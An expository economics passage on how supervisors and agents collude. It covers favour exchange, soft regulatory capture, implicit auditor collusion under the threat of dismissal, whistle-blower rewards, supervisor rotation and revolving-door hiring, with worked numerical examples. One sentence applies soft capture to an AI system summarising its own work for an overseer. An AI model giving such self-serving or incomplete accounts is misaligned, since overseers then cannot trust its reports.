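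But the pair can agree that the engineer will hide at most one finding per period. The worker then never owes more than 60. At least one finding turns up in 19 per cent of periods, which makes the future worth 68.40, enough to keep the worker paying. The pair gives up a favour only in the one period in a hundred when both findings turn up.

As the number of activities grows, the pair has to turn down fewer favours. Under Li and Powell's formula, with very many activities, the engineer can hide findings in up to 60 per cent of them in one period, although findings turn up in only about 10 per cent on average. Rare favours spread over enough activities come to resemble a steady stream of small ones, so the worker's average temptation matters more than the largest possible one. The limit on a credible payment rises from 47 towards 90 out of every 100, the same share as for the agent with a small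 stake every period.

Adding activities doesn't help if the findings all arrive together. A faulty machine might spoil the worker's output and cause a safety violation in the same week, so that the worker owes everything at once. Even when the findings are independent, adding activities won't help if the average temptation to renege is larger than the value of the future relationship.

Additional favours may also be worth less if other people can provide them. *Substitutability in Favor Exchange* (Çelebi, 2023) shows that when favours can replace one another, each new relationship adds less than the one before. For example, an engineer with ten colleagues willing to stay late loses little by offending one of them.

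### Help that requires no bargain

Some favours need no enforcement because each side already wants to do what the other would have asked for. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) describes a government that pays a regulator to estimate a firm's costs. A proper study is expensive for the regulator. The firm offers its own estimate for free, but that estimate is less accurate, which allows an efficient firm to earn more. The government can see that it has received an estimate but cannot judge its quality, so the regulator passes on the firm's estimate and saves the cost of the study.

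In this case the firm and the regulator have promised each other nothing. The regulator gains by using the firm's estimate, even without a later reward and even if the two never deal again. The condition for a self-enforcing side deal therefore doesn't apply, and shortening the relationship would not remove the problem. The same temptation exists wherever a busy supervisor relies on the agent's own account, including when an AI system summarises its work for an overseer.

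The firm offers its estimate only because the regulator could otherwise produce a better one. If the government paid too little for a study, the firm would not fear one and would keep its information to itself. The government therefore has to pay the full cost of a study even though nobody carries it out. A more capable regulator is still useful because the firm must then offer a more accurate estimate to prevent a study.

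The government could instead pay the regulator according to results. If the regulator's own study would be right nine times out of ten and the firm's estimate seven times out of ten, the study raises the chance of a right answer by only 20 percentage points, so the bonus for a right answer must be at least five times the cost of the study. The firm would then have a reason to bribe the regulator to skip the study, and the government would have to raise the bonus further to outweigh the bribe. Agrell and Gautier conclude that the government may do better to tolerate soft capture and treat the firm's estimate with caution, provided that estimate is fairly accurate and not much worse than the regulator's own.

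The main example is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety. Between 1971 and 2004, the workforce it covered doubled to 115 million, while its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100. It relied heavily on standards that trade and professional associations had written. For its 1974 rule on vinyl chloride, a chemical used in making plastic, OSHA used an estimate by industry consultants that compliance would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million.

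In 2001, the Swedish government asked the energy regulator to regulate the quality of electricity supply. The regulator endorsed a voluntary scheme from the industry's association. When parliament later pressed for independent rules, the regulator's proposal still drew on the structure and compensation amounts of the industry's scheme.

These cases show that regulators depended on information from the firms they regulated, but they don't show how much this dependence changed the rules. The vinyl chloride estimate may have been an honest mistake, since firms often find cheaper ways to comply once they have to. Agrell and Gautier also note that industry estimates seem to have become more accurate over time.

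### When is a favour just a courtesy?

Agrell and Gautier assume that a bribe would leave a trace that someone could later use to pressure the regulator. A small favour is less incriminating, but a long relationship involves many. If the owner has a 1 per cent chance of noticing each favour, the chance of noticing at least one of fifty is about 40 per cent.

The risk of discovery weakens a deal built on small favours less than one might expect. Suppose discovery ends the deal but brings no other punishment. In the comparison at the start of this section, the agent with a small stake every period could credibly pay 90 per cent of it. Even if the other agent's rare payments could never be discovered, each small favour would need a 47 per cent chance of discovery to reduce that share to the 47 per cent the other agent can pay. Fines would make frequent favours riskier, but the owner can rarely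 prove that a favour was part of a deal.

The owner can't simply ban favours either. Olszewski and Safronov's examples of everyday cooperation include employees taking over one another's duties. An owner who forbade all such help would lose a lot of useful work and still not know whether the engineer's reports were accurate.

The owner could learn more by checking whether the reports depend on the favours. It is suspicious if the engineer starts finding more faults soon after the worker stops staying late, especially if another engineer sees no change in the worker's output. But the engineer may simply think better of a helpful worker and give them the benefit of the doubt, a kind of mutual favouritism that economists have studied in the laboratory. The owner then gets lenient reports even though nobody has made a deal.

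## How does the threat of ending the relationship keep a supervisor quiet?

An agent who can have the supervisor dismissed may not need to offer any favours. If the job pays better than the supervisor's alternatives, the chance to keep it is reason enough to stay quiet. The principal then unknowingly pays for the silence through the supervisor's ordinary salary.

Acemoglu worked out when a company's auditor might hide bad news so that the manager whose reports she checks won't replace her. He calls this implicit collusion, and in his model it can happen even though regulators watch the two closely enough to make bribes impossible. Lawyers and auditors had worried about this long before economists modelled it. In 1978 C. W. Schandl, whom Acemoglu quotes, complained that professional rules disqualified an auditor whose wife owned a share in the client, but ignored the danger that a client who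 disliked the auditor's opinion would hire another auditor.

### An auditor with something to lose

The manager runs a project that is either good or bad. The shareholders would sell off a bad project, but they can't tell which kind they have. The manager wants to keep the project going even if it is bad, and always reports that it is good. The shareholders therefore need an auditor, who finds out whether it is. In some years she finds hard evidence against a bad project, and the shareholders stop it. In other years she has only soft evidence, her own professional opinion, which she can keep to herself.

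The auditor also has other duties, such as detecting fraud by employees. Each year there is a small chance that she fails at these duties and the company needs a new auditor. The shareholders can't see whether she has failed, so they let the manager decide whether to dismiss her.

Suppose the supervisor earns $100,000 a year more from this client than she could elsewhere. The interest rate is 5 per cent, and she has a 10 per cent chance each year of failing in her other duties. Her continuation factor, β, is then about 0.857, the same as for one of the pairs in the factory. Keeping the job is worth $100,000/(1 − β), or $700,000, to her.

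### The four conditions

One of Acemoglu's four conditions for implicit collusion is a long relationship between the auditor and the manager, because an auditor who expects to leave after this year has no later fees to protect. In *An Examination of the Terminal Year in an Auditor-Client Relationship*, Aier, Jones and colleagues found that auditors issued more adverse opinions in their last year with a client, although those opinions may have caused some of the departures.

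For the threat to work, the auditor must also earn a rent, meaning more than she could earn by replacing this client with another. Otherwise she would lose nothing by being dismissed, however long she had expected to stay.

The manager also needs a credible threat to dismiss the auditor. He must have the authority to dismiss her and must gain by using it after she has refused to hide something. If he keeps her, the shareholders believe her and stop the project. If she has only soft evidence, dismissing her might save it. Hard evidence would stop the project whoever the auditor was, so he would gain nothing by dismissing her.

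Finally, the dismissal must not alarm the shareholders into stopping the project anyway. They will let it continue only if managers also dismiss auditors for other reasons, which is why the auditor's other duties matter.

Suppose 100 companies have such projects, 60 of them good and 40 bad, and auditors find hard evidence against 10 of the bad ones this year. That leaves 90 projects, two thirds of them good. If shareholders expect every auditor to hide soft evidence, they will assume that managers dismiss auditors only for incompetence. At a failure rate of 10 per cent, managers dismiss 6 auditors at companies with good projects and 3 at companies with bad ones. Two thirds of the dismissals are at companies with good projects, the same share as among all 90, so shareholders learn nothing about their own project from a dismissal.

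Now suppose that shareholders expect every auditor to be honest and every manager to dismiss an auditor who gives a bad opinion. They would expect the same 6 dismissals at companies with good projects, but 30 at companies with bad ones. A dismissal would mean the project had only a 17 per cent chance of being good, and the shareholders would probably stop it.

The manager's threat is credible because the shareholders expect collusion. Acemoglu's *A Dynamic Model of Collusion* describes the same link more generally, with the credibility of the agent's threat depending on what the principal would conclude if the agent and supervisor fell out. If auditors never failed in their other duties, a manager would have no innocent reason to dismiss one. Collusion would then survive only if the shareholders held implausible beliefs about why the auditor had left.

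Real shareholders do seem to be suspicious. Ha notes in *The information content of auditor switches* that earlier studies found negative market reactions when companies changed auditors, although some changes may be good news. But the threat of dismissal is still credible if shareholders would react even more strongly to the auditor's report, because the manager would then prefer the dismissal.

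### What happens to an auditor who refuses

Suppose one auditor decides to be honest even though everyone expects auditors to collude. She tells the shareholders that the project is bad, but she has only soft evidence. The manager dismisses her and says that she failed to detect a fraud. She can protest that she lost her job for telling the truth, but an incompetent auditor could say the same thing. The shareholders can't tell the two apart, so they continue with the project.

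The next year the manager hires a new auditor, who also discovers that the project is bad. There is a 75 per cent chance that she has only soft evidence. If so, she hides it, because she expects the manager to treat her as he treated the last one. The last auditor's honesty cost him $700,000 and didn't change the shareholders' minds. The project goes on until it ends by itself or an auditor finds hard evidence.

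The shareholders cannot reliably protect themselves by stopping the project after every dismissal. If they did, managers would no longer dismiss honest auditors, so the remaining dismissals would all be innocent and the shareholders would be stopping good projects. If they went back to ignoring dismissals, managers would start dismissing honest auditors again. The shareholders would therefore sometimes have to let the project continue after a dismissal, and a manager who wants to continue no matter what would take that chance. Acemoglu concludes that collusion is the only equilibrium in this version of the model, as long as fines and bonuses are too small to make the auditor honest.

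This conclusion depends on the manager's extreme preferences, which Acemoglu calls the model's most important shortcoming. A manager with something to lose from a suspicious dismissal might keep the honest auditor.

The outcome also depends on when the replacement starts work. If the replacement reports before the shareholders decide about the project, a manager who expects her to be honest gains nothing by dismissing her predecessor. There are then two equilibria, one in which all auditors collude and one in which none do. Auditors prefer the second, because they can tell the truth and keep their jobs. But an auditor who expects other auditors to collude will collude too.

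### Which supervisors are easiest to silence?

A supervisor is easier to silence if the agent has power over her job, so the principal should avoid making the supervisor the agent's subordinate. In most organisations, supervisors rank above the people they watch. Acemoglu points out that theories that assume side deals are enforceable can't explain this, because in those theories a bribe would buy silence whatever the supervisor's rank.

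Extra duties also make collusion easier, because they give the agent more excuses for dismissing the supervisor. The principal can give those duties to someone else, for instance by hiring a second auditing firm for the company's other projects.

Extra duties can have the opposite effect if they make dismissals very common. If the auditor's chance of failing rose from 10 to 50 per cent a year, the job would be worth only about $191,000 to her, so she would have less reason to protect it. Acemoglu conjectured, but did not prove, that more frequent failures would still make collusion more likely if managers had less extreme preferences. In practice, extra work also brings extra fees, which would give the auditor more to lose.

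Collusion should be harder in a competitive market, where auditors earn smaller rents. If the auditor in the example earned only $20,000 a year more than she could elsewhere, the job would be worth $140,000 instead of $700,000. Acemoglu assumed that she earns a rent because changing auditors is expensive for the company. But *Imperfect Competition in Audit Markets and Its Effect on the Demand for Audit-Related Services* (1995) shows that if the current auditor earns rents because her costs are lower than her competitors', switching costs may reduce those rents and benefit the client.

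Even when auditors compete for new clients, the threat of losing a client may still keep them quiet. Auditors may bid below cost for the first year and expect to recover the loss through higher fees later. An auditor who does this may earn no more than a normal return over the whole relationship, but after the first year she has several profitable years to lose.

### Why fines can work better than bonuses

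The shareholders could pay the auditor a bonus, s, for reporting that the project is bad. They can also sue her if a project fails after she vouched for it. Let R be her annual rent and D the value today of the fines she can expect if she stays quiet. She will hide soft evidence if

R/(1 − β) ≥ s + D.

The left side is what the job is worth to her, including this year's rent, which Acemoglu counts as lost if she is honest.

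Suppose the project has a 20 per cent chance of ending each year, a bad project then fails 80 per cent of the time, and a court finds the supervisor liable in half of those cases. Her chance of a fine is then 8 per cent a year. That risk lasts only until the project ends, hard evidence appears or she loses her job for another reason. With the earlier figures, each dollar of the fine has an expected cost to her today of about 16 cents.

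Without fines, the bonus for a single honest report would have to exceed $700,000. A fine of $2 million would reduce the necessary bonus to about $371,000. If the fine were above $4.25 million, the shareholders would not need to offer a bonus.

A fine costs the shareholders less than a bonus, which would add to the auditor's pay when she already earns more than she needs to stay. The prospect of a fine reduces what she can expect to earn by hiding evidence, and the shareholders don't have to compensate her for it as long as she is still better off than she would be elsewhere. The best arrangement may therefore be a flat fee combined with legal liability, although this only works if the auditor can afford the fine and a court can discover what she knew.

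The shareholders may prefer to let the collusion continue. Suppose they can sell a bad project for $2 million today or let it run, with a 20 per cent chance that it eventually earns $5 million and otherwise earns nothing. Without fines, the auditor's silence about a bad project costs them about $483,000 on average, because she still passes on any hard evidence. That is less than the $700,000 bonus needed to make her honest.

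Acemoglu reached a different conclusion in a single-period model where the manager and auditor can enforce a bribe. The auditor dislikes risk and earns no more than she could elsewhere. A court may fine her after an honest mistake, so she requires higher pay to take the job. If she can falsely report a good project as bad or a bad one as good, any liability raises the shareholders' costs, and they do best to rely on a bonus for reporting a bad project. If she needs evidence to call a project bad, moderate liability helps, because a large bonus that she might not receive would also expose her to risk. If the auditor were indifferent to risk, the size of the fine would not affect the shareholders' costs.

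Acemoglu thought that the model of implicit collusion matched practice better, since most auditors face lawsuits and few receive bonuses for unfavorable reports. This is weak support, because auditors might have flat fees for other reasons, and Acemoglu acknowledged that the legal arrangements might be inefficient.

### Paying the supervisor to reveal the deal

A principal can also reward the supervisor for revealing that the agent proposed a side deal. Felli and Hortala-Vallve (2015), in *Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing*, show that this can prevent some deals at no cost. The agent expects the supervisor to reveal any proposal, so it never makes one, and the principal never pays the reward.

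In the model, an agent has either high or low productivity, and the supervisor has an imperfect idea of which. The principal pays highly productive agents a premium so that they won't pretend to be less productive. The premium is larger if the supervisor reports that the agent's productivity is probably low. A highly productive agent would therefore pay for such a report, while a less productive one gains nothing from it.

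By proposing a deal, the agent reveals that their productivity is high. The supervisor can then keep the bribe, tell the principal and collect the reward, while the agent loses the premium. To discourage false accusations, the principal fines the supervisor if the accused agent turns out to be less productive. The fine is large enough that a supervisor who is only guessing doesn't gain by accusing the agent.

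The scheme depends on what the supervisor loses by breaking a promise to the agent. Felli and Hortala-Vallve treat this loss as a fixed amount that includes damage to the supervisor's reputation and missed future opportunities. The reward exactly compensates for the loss, and the scheme works however large the loss is. But the principal has to know the amount, and the agent must have paid the bribe in advance.

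These assumptions don't fit a long exchange of favours very well. An engineer who exposes the worker loses all the favours the worker would have done in later years, and the owner can hardly know what those were worth. The owner must also be able to pay the reward, even if the engineer never collects it, or the engineer won't believe the promise. A reward that only makes up for the lost favours leaves the engineer indifferent between exposing the worker and keeping quiet. The model assumes that an indifferent supervisor does what the principal wants, but a real owner would probably have to offer a little more.

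The reward also makes blackmail possible, because a supervisor could threaten to accuse an innocent agent of proposing a deal unless the agent pays. Felli and Hortala-Vallve solve this by letting the agent report the blackmail, in which case the supervisor loses a small part of their salary.

The scheme doesn't work if the supervisor already knows everything about the agent, because the proposal then tells the supervisor nothing new. Acemoglu's auditor is in this position, since she knows the project is bad before the manager says anything. The manager doesn't even need to propose anything, because the auditor can work out what will happen if she speaks up.

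#### Immunity without a reward

Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2005), in *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions*, show that offering immunity from punishment but no reward can make matters worse by making a one-off illegal deal enforceable. Their example is an entrepreneur who bribes an official, but they note that the same reasoning applies to favours between a manager and an auditor.

Suppose the entrepreneur pays first, and both keep evidence of the deal. The fine for bribery is $100,000, and the authorities have a 10 per cent chance of discovering the deal. If the official takes the money and does nothing, the entrepreneur won't go to the police, because a confession would turn an expected fine of $10,000 into a certain one of $100,000. The entrepreneur foresees this and never pays the bribe.

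If the law reduces the fine to $5,000 for anyone who confesses, the entrepreneur can credibly threaten to hand over evidence of the deal if the official cheats. The official therefore does what the entrepreneur paid for. The entrepreneur then has no reason to confess, because confessing would lose the profits of the deal.

Poorly designed leniency can also strengthen repeated deals, because someone who takes the money and breaks the deal now risks the victim going to the police. Large rewards avoid both problems. If confessing pays more than the deal ever could, neither side can trust the other to stay silent. Buccirossi and Spagnolo acknowledge that rewards may encourage false reports, and that many people find it immoral to pay someone for exposing a crime they took part in.

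### When the threat is empty

The threat to end a relationship is not credible if the injured party would lose too much by leaving, as the engineer and the worker might. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, notes that if two parties agree to waste money, both will want to cancel the agreement when the time comes to carry it out. *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement* finds that parties who can renegotiate in every period keep cooperating even after one of them has cheated.

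In Acemoglu's model, the manager loses unusually little by dismissing an honest auditor. If he kept her, the shareholders would stop the project he cares about. The company also bears the cost of changing auditors, so most of the expense of carrying out his threat falls on the shareholders.

A manager who can't undo the auditor's report has less reason to dismiss her. Suppose her honesty costs him $30,000 a year, he has already lost this year's $30,000, and dismissing her would cost him $100,000 in disruption and suspicion. He expects her to be honest every year and a replacement to stay quiet. If his continuation factor is 0.857, the future savings from replacing her are worth $180,000 today, so he dismisses her. If it is 0.476, they are worth about $27,000, so he keeps her.

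The manager may also keep the auditor if he thinks her report was an exception. *Forgiveness in Vertical Relationships* models a similar decision, in which one party chooses how badly the other must perform before the relationship ends. An auditor who knows her manager will tolerate an occasional bad report can safely reveal small problems, but perhaps not one that would end the project.

Market power can strengthen or weaken the threat. An auditor with few competitors earns a larger rent and so has more to lose, but she is harder to replace. Acemoglu concedes that a manager might be unable to dismiss a complete monopolist. Such an auditor could report honestly without fear of dismissal, or demand favours in return for her silence. The threat is strongest against a supervisor who is easy to replace but could not find another job that pays as well.

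## Why does rotating supervisors break a side deal, and when does it fail?

Rotating supervisors makes the agent and supervisor less likely to meet again, so the agent has less to lose by breaking the deal. The principal doesn't need to catch anyone, which is useful when favours look like ordinary courtesy. Rotation fails when the two have a reason to keep the deal besides their future dealings with each other, such as the agent's reputation with future supervisors.

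### What a shorter tenure does

Suppose the principal replaces the supervisor at random with a probability of 1 in 100 each period. Supervisors then stay for 100 periods on average, and the pair has a 99 per cent chance of another period together. If the agent's patience is also 0.99, the continuation factor β is about 0.98. For an agent with a stake of 100 and a finding in one period out of ten, the formula then gives a largest credible payment of about 83. The table shows how this limit falls as tenures get shorter.

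| Average tenure in periods | Continuation factor β | Chance of another finding before the supervisor leaves | Largest credible payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 0.99 | 100% | 91 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 91% | 83 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 66% | 61 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 47% | 45 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 23% | 22 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The limit rises and falls with the chance of another finding because the agent is paying for future leniency from this particular supervisor. With an average tenure of four periods, the supervisor will probably leave before the agent has anything else to hide.

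Shortening a very long tenure achieves little. Cutting it from 100 periods to 50 lowers the limit only from 83 to 77. But the principal may not need very short tenures if it also rewards honest reports. A reward of 50 breaks the deal once the average tenure is 12 periods or less.

Rotation also weakens the threat of dismissal. Acemoglu's auditor had a job worth $700,000 to her because she had only a 10 per cent chance of losing it in any year. If rotation raised that chance to 25 per cent, the job would be worth $350,000, and the bonus needed for an honest report would fall by half. This assumes the manager has no say in where she works next.

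These figures hold only if supervisors never return. Suppose the principal has five supervisors and picks one at random each period. The agent usually faces a different supervisor each time, but can still credibly promise each one up to 66 out of 100, because each will return. With twenty supervisors the limit is 33, and with fifty it is 17. If the five tell one another whether the agent has paid, and all punish a failure to pay, the limit rises back to 91, the same as with one permanent supervisor. A regional office with only a few inspectors may therefore gain much less from rotation than its short assignments suggest.

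### Organisations that keep relationships short

Tirole pointed out in 1985 that long relationships make it easier for a supervisor and an agent to honour secret promises, so an organisation might deliberately keep those relationships short. Economists at the time mostly saw long relationships as good. Such relationships protect investments that pay off only if the partners stay together, and a long record makes it easier to judge how hard someone has worked.

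He noted that many large organisations encourage managers and supervisors to change jobs internally, and some require it. In France, the Grands Corps, elite bodies of civil servants, supply analysts and decision makers who move often and have secure pay, which makes them fairly independent of pressure from inside the organisations where they work. Companies also hire consulting firms to collect information about their operations. Consultants are expensive and often see less than an insider would, but they leave before anyone has much chance to return a favour. A scientific journal goes further by keeping its referees anonymous, so an author deals with a referee once and doesn't know whom to repay for a favourable report.

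These examples fit the theory, but they don't show that fear of side deals explains them. In a footnote, Tirole mentioned boredom and having nothing new to learn as other reasons for changing jobs. Supervisors on short assignments may also be less independent than they look. A consulting firm that hopes the same managers will hire it again has much the same reason to please them as an auditor who wants to keep a client.

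### Should the supervisor's last day be a secret?

The table assumes that nobody knows when the supervisor will leave. In theory, announcing the date works better, because the deal fails in the last period and therefore in every period before it. The most the agent in the table could credibly pay is 22 if the supervisor leaves at random after four periods on average, but zero if the departure date is fixed and known, whether it is four periods away or forty.

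The unravelling requires each side to be certain that the other is selfish. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that doubt about the other player's motives or options can restore cooperation, to a degree that depends on how many meetings are left.

Suppose the worker has $100 at stake every week and has promised the engineer favours worth $60, while the owner pays the engineer $20 for an honest report. The worker and the engineer are perfectly patient. Most workers are selfish, but a few always return a favour. Only those few will keep the promise at the last meeting, so the engineer is lenient then only if there is at least a one-in-three chance that this worker is one of them, since a one-third chance of $60 is worth the $20 the engineer gives up.

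With two meetings left, the engineer will be lenient if there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the worker is principled. A selfish worker has a reason to do the engineer the favour at this meeting, because it may win leniency at the last one. If selfish workers do the favour a quarter of the time and principled workers always do it, the engineer has a one-in-three chance of receiving it, which is just enough to make leniency worthwhile. A worker who does the favour then has a one-in-three chance of being principled, which is just enough for the engineer to be lenient at the last meeting. With three meetings left, the required chance is one in 27, and each further meeting divides it by three.

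If one worker in a hundred is principled, the engineer will be lenient with five meetings left, when leniency requires a 1 in 243 chance that the worker is principled, but not with four left, when it requires a 1 in 81 chance. A fixed tenure of four meetings therefore prevents the deal completely. With a tenure of twelve, the deal holds for the first seven meetings before selfish workers begin to cheat. A principal who relies on announced rotation dates still needs to keep tenures short.

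The transfer date must also be firm. If the principal postpones half of all transfers, and may postpone them again, the agent in the table can credibly pay about 9 at what was supposed to be the last meeting. Even slight doubt about the date may matter. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation becomes possible when the number of rounds is only slightly short of common knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on).

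People do seem to take future rounds into account. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 model directly and found that it predicted behaviour well. *Cooperation under the shadow of the future* studied games with random endings and reports that people cooperated 38 per cent of the time when there was a three-in-four chance of another round, compared with 9 per cent in one-round games. These players had nothing to hide from a principal, so the results are better evidence of how people treat the future than of how they treat a forbidden deal.

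### A new expert every period

De Chiara and Schwarz model the extreme case of rotation, in which one long-lived firm faces a new expert from a regulatory agency in every period. Because no expert regulates the firm twice, the largest credible payment calculated as in the table would be zero. The firm can still capture the experts if each of them can see how the firm treated the others.

In each period the firm wants permission to make a product that would earn it G = 20. With probability q = 0.5 the product is unsafe and would cause damage of 30 to other people. If it is unsafe, the expert finds proof. With probability η = 0.8 the expert cannot hide the proof. Otherwise the expert can hide it, but doing so brings trouble and risk equivalent to losing c = 0.5. The expert then leaves the agency, and the firm may offer the expert a job.

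The firm makes it known that experts who report nothing against it will earn more than the market rate. If it ever fails to pay this premium, all later experts will report whatever they find. The firm can't tell whether an expert hid proof or never had any, so it must pay the premium for every clean report. The product is safe in 50 per cent of periods and the expert hides proof in another 10 per cent, so the firm pays the premium in 60 per cent of periods. It gains only from the hidden proof, by an average of 2 per period.

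Let x be the premium and δ the firm's patience. Paying x today preserves a deal that will bring in q(1 − η)G and cost (1 − qη)x in an average period. The firm therefore keeps its promise if

x ≤ δ[q(1 − η)G − (1 − qη)x]/(1 − δ), which simplifies to x ≤ δq(1 − η)G/(1 − δqη).

An expert needs a premium of at least c to hide the proof, so capture becomes possible when

δ ≥ c/[q(1 − η)G + qηc].

With these values the threshold is 0.5/2.2, or about 0.23, so a firm could value next period's profits at less than a quarter of today's and still keep its promise. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the agency would have to leave about 30 years between decisions to make the firm that impatient. Changing the expert more often makes no difference, because the condition depends on the firm's patience, not on the pair's chance of staying together.

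De Chiara and Schwarz chose these values to draw a diagram, not to describe a particular industry, and the low threshold depends heavily on how easily experts can hide proof. If hiding proof cost the expert 3 instead of 0.5, the firm's patience would have to be about 0.94, and a gap of 16 months between decisions would be enough to prevent capture.

#### Why a job works and a bribe doesn't

A secret bribe can't replace the job. The next expert sees that the last report was lenient but not whether the firm paid for it. The firm could withhold the bribe without damaging its reputation, so an expert who realises this won't hide anything. Paying before the report doesn't help, because the expert can keep the money, report honestly and avoid the cost of hiding the proof.

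Unlike a secret bribe, a job is public. Later experts may not know the exact salary, but they can estimate it from the job title or from websites where employees post their pay. If the expert would be more productive elsewhere, the hire itself shows that the firm rewards leniency. The firm and the expert never need to discuss a deal, so there may be no conversation for a whistleblower to report. Bribes could work the same way where the authorities ignore obvious signs of them, and De Chiara and Schwarz point out that a firm would then want its experts to be seen driving expensive cars.

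Some evidence on American patent examiners fits this account. De Chiara and Schwarz cite work by Tabakovic and Wollmann, who found that examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later employed them. The difference was smaller when outside events, such as a recession, made those firms less likely to hire. Other inventors cited these patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had applied a lower standard rather than joined firms whose applications they admired.

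#### Closing the door after a lenient report

The government can break this deal by banning such jobs, either for all experts or, as De Chiara and Schwarz recommend, only for those who reported nothing against the firm. Suppose an expert's knowledge would add 1 to the industry's profits. Banning all experts loses 1 per period. Banning only those who reported nothing loses 0.5, because honest experts find proof against the firm half the time and remain free to join it. If the government used rewards to prevent capture instead, it would have to pay about 2.31 for every report against a firm with a patience of 0.9.

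The ban must cover the whole industry, along with the law firms and consultancies that work for it, or companies could take turns hiring one another's experts. It also requires a clear distinction between lenient and harsh reports. The United States already bars procurement officials, for a time, from accepting pay from a contractor that has received a contract above a certain size. Such a rule would be harder to write for prosecutors, because it is hard to tell whether a sentence was lenient.

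If an expert makes two reports on the same firm, the ban on taking a job there should depend on the first report rather than the second. If it depended only on the second, the expert could hide proof in the first and still take the job after an honest second report. A conditional ban can also backfire if the firm controls how safe its product is. The firm may then spend too little on safety, because it can hire an expert it wants only after an unfavourable report.

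### When supervisors warn one another

Secret bribes become possible again if experts can tell their successors whether the firm paid. The successors can then punish a firm that cheated an earlier expert, even if each hears only from their immediate predecessor. De Chiara and Schwarz find that this works only if sending the message has no downside for the sender. A departing expert gains nothing by warning a successor, so even a small downside keeps them silent. In practice, a warning usually has some downside, since a message about an unpaid bribe could reach the press or the authorities.

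Messages also make blackmail possible. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2020) studies a long-lived party that deals with a series of short-lived workers. Each worker chooses how much effort to make, and the long-lived party then decides how much to pay. Workers don't see one another's dealings but can send messages that everyone reads. If the messages are honest, the long-lived party pays to avoid a bad report, and the workers make an effort.

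A lazy worker can send the same bad report about the firm as a hard-working one. Suppose the firm has promised each expert 2 for leniency, and being lenient costs the expert 0.5. An expert could instead report honestly and then demand 1.99, threatening to tell all successors that the firm cheated if it doesn't pay. If the firm would pay 2 to avoid a bad message, it will also pay 1.99. The expert saves the 0.5 and gives up only 0.01, so no expert has a reason to be lenient. The firm then gets nothing from the arrangement, future experts have no leniency to withhold, and their threats stop working. In Barron and Guo's basic model, the only possible outcome is no effort and no payment.

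On the lodging website Airbnb, for example, some hosts changed guests' accommodation at the last minute and wrote scathing reviews of anyone who asked for a refund. These hosts used the review system, which was meant to punish bad guests, to get paid for bad service.

A supervisor has less power to blackmail the firm if successors can check what the supervisor did. Successors could then ignore complaints from any supervisor who reported against the firm, so only lenient supervisors could damage its reputation. Barron and Guo find that information about workers' effort restores some cooperation for this reason. Information about payments usually doesn't, because it doesn't reveal whether a worker deserved to be paid. Public inspection reports might therefore have the unwelcome effect of making side deals easier to protect from blackmail.

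Lasting relationships can also protect against blackmail, because a worker who expects to deal with the firm again can reward it for refusing an unfair demand. In the model, stronger relationships support more effort. Rotation removes this protection, so it may make supervisors' warnings less trustworthy even where supervisors can still talk to one another.

### Can a community keep the deal going without messages?

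Many agents may face many supervisors, as taxpayers and tax inspectors do. People who constantly change partners can sometimes enforce cooperation through their own behaviour, even if nobody passes on information. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example in which each person knows only what happened in their own encounters.

Pei (2023) explains in the lecture slides *Lecture 16* how the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation in a community. Everyone cooperates until someone cheats them, and from then on they cheat everyone they meet. One act of cheating therefore spreads until it comes back to the person who started it, so someone patient enough will not cheat first.

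The arrangement is fragile, because a single mistake can destroy cooperation for everybody. Victims may also be unwilling to respond by cheating others. Someone cheated at the very beginning knows that almost everyone else is still cooperating, and may prefer to keep it that way. In Kandori's version, victims will retaliate only if they lose a great deal by cooperating with a cheat, and in a large community that loss has to be implausibly large.

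Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, made the punishment milder. In one version, everyone sees the same random signal each period, and some signals trigger an amnesty that returns everyone to cooperating. Retaliation then does less lasting harm, so victims are willing to carry it out, but the threat still deters cheating. Ellison also showed that very patient people can cooperate without the signal by treating their encounters as several separate games, so that cheating on a Monday, for instance, affects only later Mondays. This kind of cooperation can survive a few mistakes.

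These results are about the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides gain by cheating. A side deal is more like a purchase, where the supervisor trusts the agent to pay and only the agent is tempted to cheat. Pei shows that the simple contagious punishment fails here. After one agent cheats her, a supervisor still expects the others to pay. She would lose money by being strict with them, so she doesn't spread the punishment.

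*Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) shows a way around this for large communities of very patient people. As Pei describes it for buyers and sellers, everyone first cooperates for a long time. All sellers then deliver bad goods for a known period while the buyers keep buying, after which cooperation resumes permanently. A buyer who was cheated early waits until the bad period to stop buying, when she loses nothing by refusing. Inspectors and taxpayers could hardly agree on such a timetable in secret, so this result seems a weak reason to worry about collusion in large groups of strangers.

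A deal is much easier to maintain if people can recognise who has behaved well. Kandori also shows that a community can achieve any outcome that benefits everyone if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes according to fixed rules. A firm's record of hiring friendly regulators is such a label. Rotation among strangers should therefore be more effective when agents have no public record of rewarding leniency.

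### Replacing one supervisor at a time

A side deal may survive if an organisation replaces its supervisors one by one, even when each has a known last day. *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer, 1986) showed that people with limited careers cooperate more when the organisation continues, and that it can be best to give the hardest tasks to the youngest members. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) found that nearly any mutually beneficial outcome is possible if careers are long enough and colleagues spend enough time together.

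In the factory, suppose engineers work in pairs and each stays for exactly two years, so the senior engineer leaves at the end of each year and the junior becomes the senior. The junior writes the reports. The worker has $100 at stake every year, and the owner pays the junior $20 for an honest report. At the start of the year, the worker does the senior a favour worth $60, and the junior sees this and hides the faults. By hiding them, the junior gives up $20 now and gets a $60 favour next year. If the worker doesn't do the senior the favour, the junior reports the faults that same year.

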